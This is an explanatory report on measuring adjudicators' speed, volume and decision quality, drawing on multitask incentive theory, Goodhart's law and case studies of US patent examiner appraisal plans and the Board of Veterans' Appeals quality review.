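# Scoring automated decision-makers on speed, volume and the quality of their reasons

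## What is measured, and why one combined score invites gaming

Adjudication means deciding individual cases under a set of rules, such as whether a claimant gets a disability benefit, an asylum seeker may stay, or an insurer pays for an operation. Agencies, courts and insurers decide very large numbers of cases, and the people who run them want to know how well each decision-maker is doing. So they count the finished cases, time them, and check some for mistakes. Some organizations now also hand parts of the work to software, and need a way to score it.

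Most of the trouble with scoring adjudicators arises because their decisions are easier to count and time than to check for mistakes. Checking is slow, and its results are open to dispute. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a report for a federal advisory body, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), observes that agencies have fairly straightforward measures of timeliness but that their measures of accuracy remain underdeveloped.

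### Four measures of one claim

Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury applies for a disability benefit. His file contains a report from his doctor, a hospital scan and an assessment by the agency's medical examiner. An adjudicator reads the file, perhaps holds a hearing, grants or denies the claim, and writes down why.

*Throughput*, which agencies also call productivity or production, is the number of cases an adjudicator decides in a given time. Deciding the worker's claim adds one to it, whatever the outcome. *Timeliness* is how long he waits for his decision, or whether it reaches him by a deadline. *Decision quality* is whether the outcome is right in law and fact and whether the agency followed a proper procedure. In the worker's case, it depends on whether the agency correctly judged if he meets the legal test for disability and gave him the hearing the rules require. *Reasoned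 quality* is the quality of the written explanation, which should address the evidence and the rules, support the outcome, and give a reader enough to check the reasoning.

Each of these measures can improve while the others stay the same or get worse. An adjudicator who picks the simplest new files will raise her throughput while the worker, whose file is thick, waits longer. A supervisor who moves the oldest files to the front of the queue will meet more deadlines without anyone deciding more cases. A denial by someone who never opened the scan is quick and on time, but it may well be wrong.

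Sound reasons and correct outcomes do not always go together either. Ho and colleagues describe an adjudicator who applies a five-factor legal test, gets two of the factors wrong and still reaches the correct result. The worker has no complaint, but the next claimant might, because the same mistake can change the result in a closer case. The reverse also happens, as when a clear, well-organised denial rests on a misread scan.

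Agencies define "quality" differently. The US Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, wants decisions that are factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and compliant with policy. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' job disputes, includes writing style and citation format. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission counts timeliness as part of quality. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), the formal recommendation that came out of that year's study, also lists timeliness among the things reviewers should assess, but warns that a system which overemphasizes it "may overlook problems of decisional accuracy". That risk is a good reason to keep timeliness separate from quality.

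### How agencies measure quality

The easiest evidence to collect is the *appeal result*, because the agency already has it. If a higher body overturns a decision or sends it back to be decided again (a remand), something probably went wrong. But appeals show only the errors that someone contests. The worker will not appeal if his claim is wrongly granted, and often nobody else has the right to. Appealing a wrongful denial takes money, stamina and preferably a lawyer. Those who do appeal choose the cases they expect to win, and the result can take years.

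A low reversal rate may therefore mean that decisions were good or that claimants gave up. One study cited by Ho and colleagues found errors about as common in unappealed cases as in the whole caseload. They still think appeals can help flag possible problems, since an adjudicator or type of case with an unusual number of remands deserves a look. ACUS likewise tells agencies to learn from appeals without relying on them alone.

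*Review of sampled files* avoids the selection problem. A reviewer samples decisions at random, or more heavily from categories that look risky, and checks whether the record and the law support them. This covers both wrongful grants and denials that no one contested. The Social Security Administration's *Disability Case Review of Administrative Law Judge Hearing Decisions*, a public dataset, gives separate agreement rates for favorable and unfavorable decisions, so a good record on grants does not obscure a problem with wrongful denials.

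The weak point here is the reviewer's standard. A lenient reviewer passes any arguable decision, while a strict one substitutes his own judgment where reasonable people differ. Ho and colleagues also warn that pressure to show better accuracy figures may lead reviewers to relax their standard, and they point to an agency where this happened without a formal rule change. The accuracy rate then rises even though the decisions haven't changed. A reviewer who checks only whether the file supports the outcome may also find nothing wrong when nobody requested the worker's scan.

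In a *blind re-decision*, a second person decides the same case without knowing the first result, so the first result can't influence the second. Comparing the two also shows how much the outcome depends on who decides. *The Bellman Report*, from the Social Security Administration, describes an exercise in which two units separately re-decided a set of disability cases, each without knowing the original judge's decision or the other unit's. The judges had allowed 64 percent of the claims. The Appeals Council, the agency's internal appeal body, allowed 48 percent. Because both decided the same cases on the same evidence, they must have reached different results in at least 16 of every 100.

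A disagreement like that shows that someone erred or that the rule allows both answers, but the comparison alone can't show which. Agreement doesn't prove that the answer is right, because two people trained on the same mistaken guidance will make the same mistake.

The last measure is a *checklist for the written reasons*. A reviewer or a program checks whether the text identifies the legal issues, deals with the main evidence and applies the current rule. A short article in The Regulatory Review describes a Social Security tool that flags more than 30 types of possible error in a draft before the decision goes out. Such a tool can check every decision, while human reviewers manage only a small sample. But a checklist covers only the text, so a denial based on a misread scan may pass every item. Adjudicators who know the items can also write paragraphs that satisfy them.

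### Why rewards on the count draw effort from the care

An agency in this position trusts its count of cases decided but only partly trusts its few other measures. Rewarding only that count goes wrong because most jobs contain several tasks, and a reward for one also steers attention away from the others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) made this argument to explain why employers so often pay flat wages even when they have decent measures of output and workers who respond to incentives.

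Suppose the agent in the model is an adjudicator who divides her effort between finishing cases, *t*₁, and getting them right, *t*₂. Her effort has a personal cost C(*t*₁, *t*₂) and brings the agency a benefit B(*t*₁, *t*₂). The agency observes only a noisy signal of *t*₁, *x* = *t*₁ + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ². It pays her α*x* + β, where β is a fixed wage and α is the rate for each unit of measured output. Her pay does not depend on *t*₂, because the agency cannot observe it.

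She now raises her effort on volume until one more unit costs her exactly what it pays, α. She is paid nothing for care, so she supplies only what she would give unpaid, out of pride or conscience, which the model allows for. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, more effort on one makes the other more costly to her, so a higher α raises *t*₁ and lowers *t*₂.

An agency that foresees all this should set the rate at

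$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

The subscripts mark marginal effects. B₁ is the value to the agency of a little more volume, and B₂ is the value of a little more care. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of care she drops for each extra unit of volume. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra volume minus the value of the care it displaces. The denominator lowers the rate further if she dislikes risk (*r*) and the measure is noisy (σ²).

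Suppose an extra unit of volume and an extra unit of care are each worth 1, volume is counted without error, and each extra unit of volume displaces 0.8 units of care. The best reward per unit of volume is then 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, compared with 1 if there were no second task. The reward falls by four fifths because care isn't measured, even though volume is measured perfectly. If the displaced care were worth more than the extra volume, the best reward would be negative, and the agency would do better to discourage output than to reward it.

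The paper's starkest result concerns a home-repair contractor. The homeowner can easily measure whether the job is finished on time but not how carefully the contractor attends to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless to them. The contractor can shift effort freely between the two, so any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put all that effort into finishing on time. The best contract is therefore a flat wage, even for a contractor who does not mind risk.

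This argument assumes that the contractor takes some satisfaction in work up to a certain point, will do that much for a flat wage, and will divide the effort as the customer asks. Many judges and claims officers are surely like this. Where they are not, a flat wage produces little effort of any kind, and the case for giving up on incentives is weaker.

One remedy the model suggests is to measure quality better. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that factories which do use piece rates tend to watch quality closely. Another remedy is to split the job, giving one person the countable tasks under strong incentives and someone else the rest under weak ones. A benefits office could pay clerks for each file they assemble and pay adjudicators a salary.

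This argument applies in part to software, even though software has no taste for leisure and no fear of an uneven income. The two economists point out that the argument does not need risk aversion. It does need both tasks to draw on something scarce, which for an automated decision-maker could be computing time per case or the attention of the company that builds and tunes it.

Ytsma (2022), in *Effort and Selection Effects of Performance Pay in Knowledge Creation*, tested a version of the model on German professors. A pay reform put everyone appointed after it on performance pay and left existing contracts on a scale that rose with age, so she could compare academics who got their first tenured post just before the reform with those who got it just after. Performance pay raised the quantity of research by 14 to 18 percent, but it lowered the average quality of publications by 9 to 10 percent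 and produced no additional work of the highest quality.

Quality-adjusted output also rose, so the result was not purely a loss. The response came from the prospect of negotiating a better salary later, and bonuses for performance on the job had no additional effect. Adjudicators who receive no bonus may therefore still focus on the number of decisions they make if their next post depends on it.

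### Goodhart's law and the types of gaming

So far, the adjudicator in the model has only done more of what raises its score, without cheating. *Gaming* means raising a score without improving, or while harming, what the score is meant to measure. The term covers this behavior as well as cheating.

The economist Charles Goodhart gave the best-known statement of the problem when writing about British monetary policy. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control ...". The number of cases an adjudicator closes may track her diligence quite well as long as nobody rewards her for that number. Once her career depends on it, she has reason to close cases in ways unrelated to diligence, and the number stops tracking how diligent she is.

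In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) sorted gaming into types that economists had documented in Soviet factories, and looked for those types in England's National Health Service.

*Ratchet effects* arise when managers base next year's target on this year's result. A sensible factory director beat the plan by 5 percent and never by 25, because a large excess would have led to a much higher target the next year. An adjudicator who could decide 50 cases a month against a target of 40 has the same reason to stop at 42.

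*Threshold effects* arise when everyone faces the same fixed target. Those below it try harder, and those well above it can let their performance slip. An agency with a 90-day deadline should expect many decisions on day 88, and perhaps little hurry over a claim that has reached day 91. Basing each person's target on their past performance, a usual remedy, reduces threshold effects but strengthens the ratchet effect, and a common target does the opposite.

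*Output distortion* is the pursuit of a target in ways that harm something important that nobody measures. The eye clinic at one English hospital met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. According to a parliamentary committee, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and this was probably an undercount.

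Some of the gaming involved altering the data. Ambulances had to reach 75 percent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit, which produced a spike in the records at eight minutes. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. The official figure for 2004/05 was 96 percent, but in a survey 77 percent of patients said they had been dealt with in that time.

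Waiting times in England do seem to have fallen. By March 2003 almost nobody there was recorded as waiting more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10 percent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which used the English regime. Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody had audited the figures systematically.

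The English regime combined about 50 kinds of targets into a single star rating for each organisation. A hospital trust with the top rating of three stars could contain a very poor clinical service, and a trust with no stars could contain an excellent one. One study of adult critical care found no relationship between star ratings and clinical quality.

### Adding and multiplying

A star rating of this kind is a *composite score*, one number made from several measures. Agencies like composites because a single number lets them rank people and decide on pay or promotion. The US patent office, for instance, adds four elements together to give each examiner one rating.

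The standard reference on building such scores is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), produced with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and written mainly with rankings of countries in mind. Cases per week and percent correct have different units, so the builder first has to put them on a common scale. One way is to divide each result by a target. The usual composite is then a weighted sum,

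$$CI = w_1 I_1 + w_2 I_2 + \dots + w_Q I_Q$$

where each *I* is a measure on the common scale and the weights *w* lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The main alternative multiplies the measures, with the weights as exponents:

$$CI = I_1^{w_1} \times I_2^{w_2} \times \dots \times I_Q^{w_Q}$$

The sum allows full *compensation*, meaning that a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another at a constant rate. In the handbook's illustration, a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators has the same arithmetic average as one that scores 6 on all four, but their geometric averages are 2.14 and 6. The geometric average also gives the first country more reason to improve its weak indicators, because one extra point on any of them raises its score by 19 percent, while an extra point raises the second country's score by 4 percent.

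According to the OECD handbook, a weight in either formula is a rate of exchange, though people tend to read it as a statement of importance. Equal weights on throughput and quality commit the agency to accepting a fixed amount of one in return for the other. The handbook says an agency that would refuse this trade should use neither formula. Mazziotta and Pareto (2022) place the geometric mean among the methods in which a high score on one measure makes up only partly, or not at all, for a low score on another. They also include the minimum, which ignores every measure except the worst.

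### Twenty careful cases or forty quick ones

Suppose an adjudicator has 40 hours and a target of 40 cases. She can decide 20 cases and get 90 percent of them right, or decide all 40 and get 75 percent right.

| | 20 cases, 90% correct | 40 cases, 75% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput against target | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Decision quality | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Additive score, equal weights | 0.70 | 0.875 |
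| Geometric score, equal weights | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Lower of the two measures | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Meets a floor of 85% correct | yes | no |
| Right decisions | 18 | 30 |
| Wrong decisions | 2 | 10 |

The fast option comfortably wins the additive score with equal weights, and it can still win when quality has more weight than speed. With weight *w* on throughput, the slow option scores 0.5*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) and the fast one scores *w* + 0.75(1 − *w*). They tie at *w* = 0.15/0.65, or about 23 percent, so an agency could give quality three quarters of the weight and still reward the faster worker.

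That tipping point also depends on the target. If the agency had set the target at 80 cases, both throughput scores would halve, and speed would need a weight of 37.5 percent for the faster system to win. The target therefore acts as a second, much less visible weight.

At equal weights, she would score 0.70 for deciding 40 cases with 40 percent correct, the same as for deciding 20 cases with 90 percent correct. If each claim is a yes-or-no question, she could exceed that score by tossing a coin for all 40, because she would get about half of them right.

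The geometric mean penalizes imbalance, but here it penalizes the wrong person, the careful worker, because her throughput of 0.50 is the lowest figure in the table. Using the minimum penalizes her for the same reason. Under the geometric formula, the faster worker wins even if speed has a weight of only about 21 percent. At equal weights, the formula ranks people by how many cases they get right, because throughput times accuracy equals the number of right decisions divided by 40. The number of wrong decisions does not affect the ranking.

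A *quality floor*, a minimum level of quality that a worker must reach before any other measure counts, does reverse the choice. With the floor at 85 percent correct, the slow option passes and the fast one fails, however high its throughput. But the careful worker now has a reason to drift from 90 percent toward 85, which is the threshold effect again, and an agency that checks only a handful of files cannot tell 84 percent from 86.

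It is also not obvious that the floor picks the better option. The fast worker gets 30 claims right and 10 wrong, while the slow one gets 18 right and 2 wrong. The fast worker's 20 extra claims therefore add 12 right decisions and 8 wrong ones, an accuracy of 60 percent. If a right decision adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts *c*, the totals are 30 − 10*c* and 18 − 2*c*, which are equal at *c* = 1.5. The fast worker is better if an error does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right decision does good.

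This calculation leaves out the 20 people the slow worker has not yet reached. If each of them loses *d* by waiting, the break-even harm from an error rises to 1.5 + 2.5*d*. With *d* at 0.2, for example, speed remains the better choice until the harm from an error is twice the value of a right decision.

The type of error also matters. A wrongful denial leaves a disabled warehouse worker without his benefit, and a wrongful grant spends public money on someone who is not entitled to it. Few people would consider the two equally serious, yet ten errors in any combination give the same 75 percent.

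## US patent examiners: four elements added into one rating

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) uses a weighted sum to rate almost 9,000 examiners. An examiner decides whether an invention deserves a patent, which lets its owner stop others from using the invention for up to 20 years. The invention must be new, not be an obvious step from what came before, and meet a few other legal tests. To check the first two, the examiner searches the *prior art*, meaning earlier patents and scientific literature.

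Most applications take more than one round. The examiner first sends the applicant an *office action*, a written decision with reasons, which often rejects some of the claims. The applicant argues back or amends the claims, and the examiner then allows the patent or issues a final rejection. The applicant can appeal a final rejection or pay for another round. Appeals reveal little about wrongly granted patents, because challengers take fewer than 1 percent of patents to the office's appeal board.

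Each examiner's performance appraisal plan has four elements. *Production* means throughput, and *docket management* means timeliness. *Quality* covers the decision and the clarity of the written reasons. The fourth element, *professionalism and stakeholder interaction*, covers conduct toward applicants and colleagues.

The USPTO published its latest weights in a set of briefing slides, *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025). An older plan survives because Budens, then president of the examiners' union, gave Congress a copy in *Statement of Robert D. Budens* (2014).

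| Element | Fiscal 2015 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 35% | 30% | 40% |
| Quality | 35% | 30% | 40% |
| Docket management | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Professionalism | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Production and quality have equal weights in all three years, while the weight of docket management changes the most. In fiscal 2025, a one-level gain in production made up for a one-level drop in timeliness. Since fiscal 2026 began on 1 October 2025, it has made up for a four-level drop.

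### Two counts for every application

The office measures output in *counts*, and a standard application is worth two. The first action earns 1.25 counts because the office wants examiners to do most of their searching and thinking at the start. Later steps earn up to 0.5 each.

USPTO's *Patent Examiner Performance Appraisal Plan (PAP) Guidelines* (2012) contains the fullest public list of the counts examiners earned for each action. An examiner earned 1.25 counts for a first rejection, 0.25 for a final rejection and 0.5 if the applicant then gave up, for a total of 2. An examiner who allowed the application straight away earned all 2 counts for a single action. A second rejection that was not final earned nothing, so an examiner who found better prior art halfway through and had to reopen the argument received no counts for the extra round.

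The hours allotted for the two counts depend on the technology and the examiner's grade. For an examiner at grade 12 of the federal pay scale, the office allots from about 19 hours for the simplest technologies to about 35 for the most complex. It divides that allotment by a *position factor* for everyone else. The factor is 0.55 at grade 5 and 1.35 for a grade 14 examiner with full authority to sign decisions. A junior examiner may get 30.2 hours for a fishing lure application, more than twice what the most senior examiner gets for the same application.

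The production score compares the hours an examiner has earned with the hours she has worked:

$$\text{Production} = \frac{(\text{counts}/2) \times \text{hours allotted per application}}{\text{hours spent examining}} \times 100$$

Budens gave an example from biotechnology, where a grade 12 examiner was allotted 25.9 hours per application. For a grade 14 examiner, that figure was divided by 1.35 and increased by the 2.5 hours that everyone received at the time, which gave 21.7 hours. Six counts, equivalent to three applications, were therefore worth about 65 hours, and a grade 14 examiner who earned them in 64 hours of examining scored 102 percent. In the office's 2025 example, an examiner earns credit for 72.7 hours in 69 hours of work and scores 105 percent.

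Supervisors then turn the percentage into one of five ratings. The last column below gives the 2015 plan's point bands for the overall rating.

| Rating | Production, fiscal 2025 | Production, fiscal 2026 | Overall points, 2015 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Outstanding | 110% or more | 110% or more | 460–500 |
| 4 Commendable | 103–109% | 105–109% | 380–459 |
| 3 Fully successful | 95–102% | 100–104% | 290–379 |
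| 2 Marginal | 88–94% | 90–99% | 200–289 |
| 1 Unacceptable | below 88% | below 90% | 100–199 |

The minimum for a fully successful rating rose from 95 to 100 percent in October 2025, so an examiner at 96 percent went from fully successful to marginal. An examiner who was just meeting the old minimum must now produce about 5.3 percent more. Grade 15 examiners face a second increase because the office also raised their position factor from 1.35 to 1.45. If that factor applies to their whole time allotment, they have 7 percent less time for each application, and those who were just meeting the old minimum must produce about 13 percent more in total.

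Examiners can also raise their score without examining any faster, by recording some of their working hours as leave. Vacation, sick leave and training do not count as examining hours, and in 2025 examining took up about 77 percent of a standard 80-hour fortnight. Some examiners have described booking vacation and then working through it. If the examiner in the office's example had recorded 8 of her 69 hours as leave, she would have earned the same 72.7 hours in an official 61, and her score would have risen from 105 to 119 percent. Nobody has measured how common this practice is. It also hides how long the work takes, so the allotted time looks more adequate than it is.

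### The clock on the examiner's desk

Docket management measures how long an application sits with the examiner. Under the 2015 plan, the clock started when the application reached her docket and stopped when she submitted her work. The office expected an average of 28 days for a new application and 56 for an applicant's amendment. The score for each type of work was

$$\text{Score} = \left(2 - \frac{\text{actual average days}}{\text{expected average days}}\right) \times 100$$

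An examiner who averaged 21 days on new applications scored 125 percent, and one who averaged 35 days scored 75 percent. The score excluded the time an application spent waiting to reach an examiner's docket. That is reasonable, since examiners don't control the queue, but it meant an examiner could be rated outstanding on timeliness even if her applicants had already waited a very long time.

The office has now cut the element's weight by two-thirds and relies partly on direct controls instead. Examiners must finish their oldest case every two weeks, and the office has shortened their dockets from about three months of work to about two.

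### How an examiner can fail every review and pass

Supervisors read every office action that a junior examiner writes. For all examiners, they must also do in-depth reviews that cover every claim in the application. The 2026 plan raises the minimum number of these reviews from two per quarter to four. It also requires supervisors to briefly check every first action a senior examiner writes before the office mails it. They read the independent claims, which define the invention without relying on another claim, and any dependent claims the examiner means to allow.

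Supervisors look for *clear error*, which is a lenient standard. Under the 2015 plan, an action contained a clear error only if it was unreasonable and nobody could have justified it at the time. If the examiner and the supervisor disagreed and both positions were reasonable, there was no error.

In *Intellectual Property* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a much larger problem in how the office calculates error rates. The office divides the number of reviews that found a clear error by the number of actions the examiner issued that year, including the great majority that no supervisor reviewed. An average examiner issued about 140 actions and had to have at least eight reviewed. If all eight contained a clear error, her error rate was 8/140, or 5.7 percent, which was within the 6.49 percent limit for a fully successful rating.

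Doubling the number of reviews makes this less absurd. If the office has kept the formula and the limit, an examiner who gets all 16 reviews wrong would now have an error rate of 11.4 percent and fail. She could still get nine wrong and pass, with a rate of 6.4 percent.

The same formula lets production affect the quality score. An examiner charged with ten errors in a year fails if she issues 140 actions, because her error rate is 7.1 percent. If she issues 155 actions and supervisors still find ten errors, the rate falls to 6.45 percent and she passes, although her examining has not improved. The obvious fix is to divide the errors by the number of actions reviewed.

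GAO found other reasons to distrust the quality ratings. Supervisors did not have to choose files at random, and one examiner said their supervisor let examiners pick which actions to submit. Five errors in one action counted as one, and supervisors could leave an error out of the calculation. Officials with experience of the reviews said they usually coached an examiner the first time or two instead of charging an error.

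In fiscal 2023, about 84 percent of examiners received one of the top two quality ratings. The department that includes the patent office defines the higher rating as "rare, high-quality performance". A separate quality unit reviews randomly chosen work but does not rate individual examiners. It found that 16 percent of its sample that year failed at least one of the four main legal requirements.

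### The strong count and the weak review

Under the 2015 plan, the supervisor multiplied each element's rating by its weight and added the results. Take an examiner with a 5 on production, a 2 on quality and a 3 on the other two elements. With the 2026 weights, her score is

$$0.4 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 3 = 3.4$$

An examiner who is satisfactory on all four elements scores 3.0, so the fast examiner with marginal quality ranks higher. Her 340 points on the old scale are also well within the fully successful band.

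The 2015 plan designated production, quality and docket management as *critical*. If any critical element was rated below fully successful, the overall rating could be no higher than the lowest rating on a critical element, so our examiner would have been rated marginal instead. This override is a quality floor, as described earlier, except that it also applies to speed.

It is not certain that this still holds. The USPTO slides for 2026 keep the names of the five ratings and label all four elements critical, which suggests that the override still applies, but they do not describe the override or the point bands.

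Even with the override, an examiner above the floor can offset a lower score on one element with a higher score on another. An examiner with a 5 on production and a 3 on everything else scores 3.8 under the 2026 weights, compared with 3.6 under the 2025 weights. A 3.8 corresponds to 380 on the old point scale, which is the lowest score rated commendable. If the old bands still applied, high production alone would be enough to earn this second-highest rating under the 2026 weights, but not under the 2025 weights.

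She could get the same 3.8 with a 5 on quality and a 3 on production, so the two elements count equally under the plan. But when nearly everyone scores 4 or 5 on an element, it does little to separate examiners, whatever its weight. If quality ratings stay as generous as they were in 2023, most of the differences in examiners' overall ratings will come from production.

### What examiners say they put first

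GAO held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners, grouped by experience and field. They said that the office cares more about volume than thoroughness, and that they act accordingly. "The quality should be good enough and [output] should be as high as possible," one said. Bonuses rewarded production and timeliness, but nothing comparable rewarded quality. This is close to the arrangement that, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, draws effort away from quality. In most of the groups, examiners said they often run out of time before completing a thorough search for prior art.

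Fifty people is a small sample of a workforce this size, and examiners have an interest in being given more time. But the same complaint appears in the office's own surveys, which go to more than 700 examiners twice a year, and GAO heard much the same in 2016. The complaint is good evidence of what examiners believe the office wants, though it doesn't show how many bad patents result.

In 2019 the patent office gave examiners an average of 9 percent more time for each application. It later reported that the number of office actions failing a legal requirement had dropped 27 percent, from 2,708 in fiscal 2020 to 1,984 in fiscal 2023. That fits the view that extra time improves the work. However, these are counts, not rates, and the office introduced a new appraisal plan and new search tools in the same period, so extra time alone can't be credited with the drop. Officials have also said that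 more time brings diminishing returns.

The patent office presented its fiscal 2021 appraisal plan as a shift toward quality. The plan put more emphasis on finding the best prior art early, but GAO found that the office never assessed whether examination became more thorough as a result.

Production and quality already had equal weights of 35 percent each in the 2015 plan, although GAO credits the 2021 changes with making them equal. IPWatchdog's *Does the USPTO's Roadmap to Improved Patent Quality Lead to Lake Wobegon?*, a hostile but detailed comparison of the plans, points out that the weight for quality fell from 35 percent to 30. It also reports that the maximum error rate for the top quality rating rose from 4.49 percent to 6.49. GAO also found that the office had loosened the limits for the top two ratings, though it dates the change to fiscal 2022. Under the new limits, an examiner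 with a clear error in each of eight reviews could have had an error rate low enough for "outstanding".

### Work that arrives in the last week

The office measures performance by fortnight, quarter and year, and some bonuses depend on a quarterly threshold. An examiner at 107 percent with a week to go has a strong reason to gain the 3 percent needed to reach it. Bevan and Hood described this threshold effect in hospitals. The risk here is that the examiner will rush the searches for the last few applications.

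The office has known about this for years. Its 2012 guidelines allowed a "heightened" review of anyone who handed in a "grossly disproportionate" amount of work in the last two weeks of a quarter or year, but did not define that amount. After GAO's 2016 review, the office analyzed output in the final weeks of the quarter to see whether examiners were rushing to reach a bonus and approving weaker patents. GAO mentions the analysis in a footnote and gives no result. The 2026 plan still lists "submitting work regularly" among the activities that count toward professionalism. This shows that managers thought bunching likely enough to write rules about it, but not how much occurs or how much worse the late work is.

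A leaked draft of an internal report alleged that examiners could submit incomplete actions for credit, finish them later and still collect their bonuses, a practice examiners call "mortgaging". Budens told Congress that neither the patent office nor the union had ever condoned it, and that the office had issued new guidance against it in June 2013. He also acknowledged that a few examiners had received bonuses while they had overdue cases. The office and the union then changed the award rules so that an examiner with more than one overdue case in any category no longer qualified for the timeliness bonus.

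### Changing the price of an interview

The office can change what examiners do by changing how many counts or hours it gives them for each task. The 2026 plan does this in several places.

In an *interview*, the examiner and the applicant discuss the claims and try to settle what is wrong with them. Examiners held about six interviews for every ten applications that ended or were refiled in fiscal 2025. They used to get an extra hour for each interview. They now get one hour for each new application or further round of examination that the applicant pays for, however many interviews it takes, and need a supervisor's approval for more. The patent office says this promotes interviews. Patently-O, a patent law blog that spoke to examiners, expects it to discourage long ones. The blog also reports that a deputy commissioner told examiners they could not use the new rule to refuse a second interview,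 so they would have to do that work without automatic credit. An examiner in one GAO focus group said that asking for more time was "a cardinal sin" in that examiner's unit.

Another change affects the *Patent Prosecution Highway*, a scheme for applications whose claims another country's patent office has already examined and found allowable. These used to earn the full two counts and now earn 1.5. In a field where an application is worth 24 hours, the examiner's credit falls from 24 hours to 18. The US office says these cases take less work, and examiners do allow them at the first action about twice as often as others. Full credit for less work would over-reward the examiner, so there is a fair argument for the cut. But it also leaves less time to check the foreign office's conclusion, and Patently-O predicts that foreign applicants will find it easier to get US patents. The effect on the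 whole system should be small, because only about 1.8 percent of filings use the scheme.

The office also changed the credit for reading the lists of prior art that applicants must disclose. An examiner used to earn an extra hour for considering ten pages of such a list, and the threshold is now 50 references. A flat hour is a poor match for this work because the time it takes varies widely. When 36 examiners in the office's research unit logged their time, about 29 percent of the lists with more than 100 references took less than an hour, and about 41 percent took three to four hours. In a second trial, some of the examiners decided on patentability before reading the list. In the preliminary results, about 93 percent of them did not change their first action after reading it. Giving less credit for this reading may therefore do little harm to quality, though an examiner who gets one of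 the important lists will lose hours on it.

### The dispute over the 2026 plan

The office argues that "fully successful" should mean meeting the whole target, not 95 percent of it. It also argues that the new weights match the core of the job, and that more frequent reviews catch mistakes earlier and give it a better basis for recognizing good work. The review of first actions is probably the strongest part of this case, since a supervisor who spots a missed reference before the letter goes out can still prevent the harm. The added reviews also answer part of GAO's criticism, although the slides do not mention random selection or a new error formula.

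Examiners object that the office has raised output and scrutiny together without giving them more time. Those who spoke to Patently-O described more work for lower bonuses. They had also lost their union rights the month before, on national security grounds, which made it easier for the office to impose the plan. In the plan's first week, Robertson (2025) reported in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* that other examiners predicted patent quality would slip. These examiners had a stake in the result and made their predictions before the plan had produced any data.

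Much now depends on the supervisors, who have twice as many in-depth reviews to do and must also check every senior examiner's first action. A supervisor who is short of time can finish these reviews and checks fastest by finding no errors.

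## The US Board of Veterans' Appeals: random quality review beside production quotas

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, part of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), drew draft decisions at random, had a separate team of attorneys review them, and reported the share without errors separately from its output. This avoided two problems with US patent reviews, in which supervisors could choose which files to review and examiners could lower their error rates by issuing more actions. The Board reported an accuracy rate of 94 percent for 2018, but the court that hears appeals from it had for years been sending back most of the Board decisions it reviewed.

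### What the Board decides

Veterans with an injury or illness from military service apply for compensation to a regional office of the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), a part of the VA separate from the Board. Veterans who disagree with the office's decision can appeal to the Board. Their files often run to thousands of pages. The Board's attorneys draft decisions, and its veterans law judges sign them. A judge can grant the benefit, deny it, or remand the case to the regional office to collect missing evidence or correct a mistake.

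A veteran who loses at the Board can appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of the VA and considers no new evidence. The court can affirm or reverse the Board's decision, but it usually remands the case, which sends it back for a new decision without granting the benefit.

### Quotas for judges and attorneys

The Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, an increase of 62 percent. The law professors Ho and Marcus, who had studied the Board, wrote about this in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion article on the website of SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. They put a judge's workload at 25 to 30 cases a week, or 80 to 96 minutes per case in a 40-hour week. Divided among some 90 judges, the 2018 output is about 18 cases a week over the whole year, so the range of 25 to 30 probably describes a full working week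 without leave. One judge told them, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed."

The attorneys have quotas too, and the Board has raised them at least twice. In 2017 about 100 attorneys sent Congress a statement of lost confidence, in which they blamed inaccurate decisions on a higher quota, mismanagement and poor training. The VA raised the attorneys' quota again shortly after it ended its union agreements in 2025, according to *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*, a 2026 NOTUS news report. Attorneys must now meet a target every two weeks, but the report doesn't give the old or new number.

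Remands count toward the Board's output. Liermann (2023), who testified to Congress for the organization Disabled American Veterans, reported that the Board decided 70,584 cases under its older appeals rules in fiscal 2023. It remanded 44 percent of them, or about 31,000. Many of these cases return to the Board, and each new decision adds to the count. Nearly 60 percent of the returned cases waiting at the Board in 2022 had already gone back to a regional office at least twice.

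### The Quality Review program

The Board began scoring its accuracy in fiscal 1998. As GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) describes, reviewers checked whether a decision addressed every issue, accounted for all the evidence, cited the right law, explained how the judge reached the result, respected due process and met the rules on format. A decision with an error in any of these areas failed. The Board reported accuracy of 84 to 87 percent on this test in fiscal 1999 to 2001.

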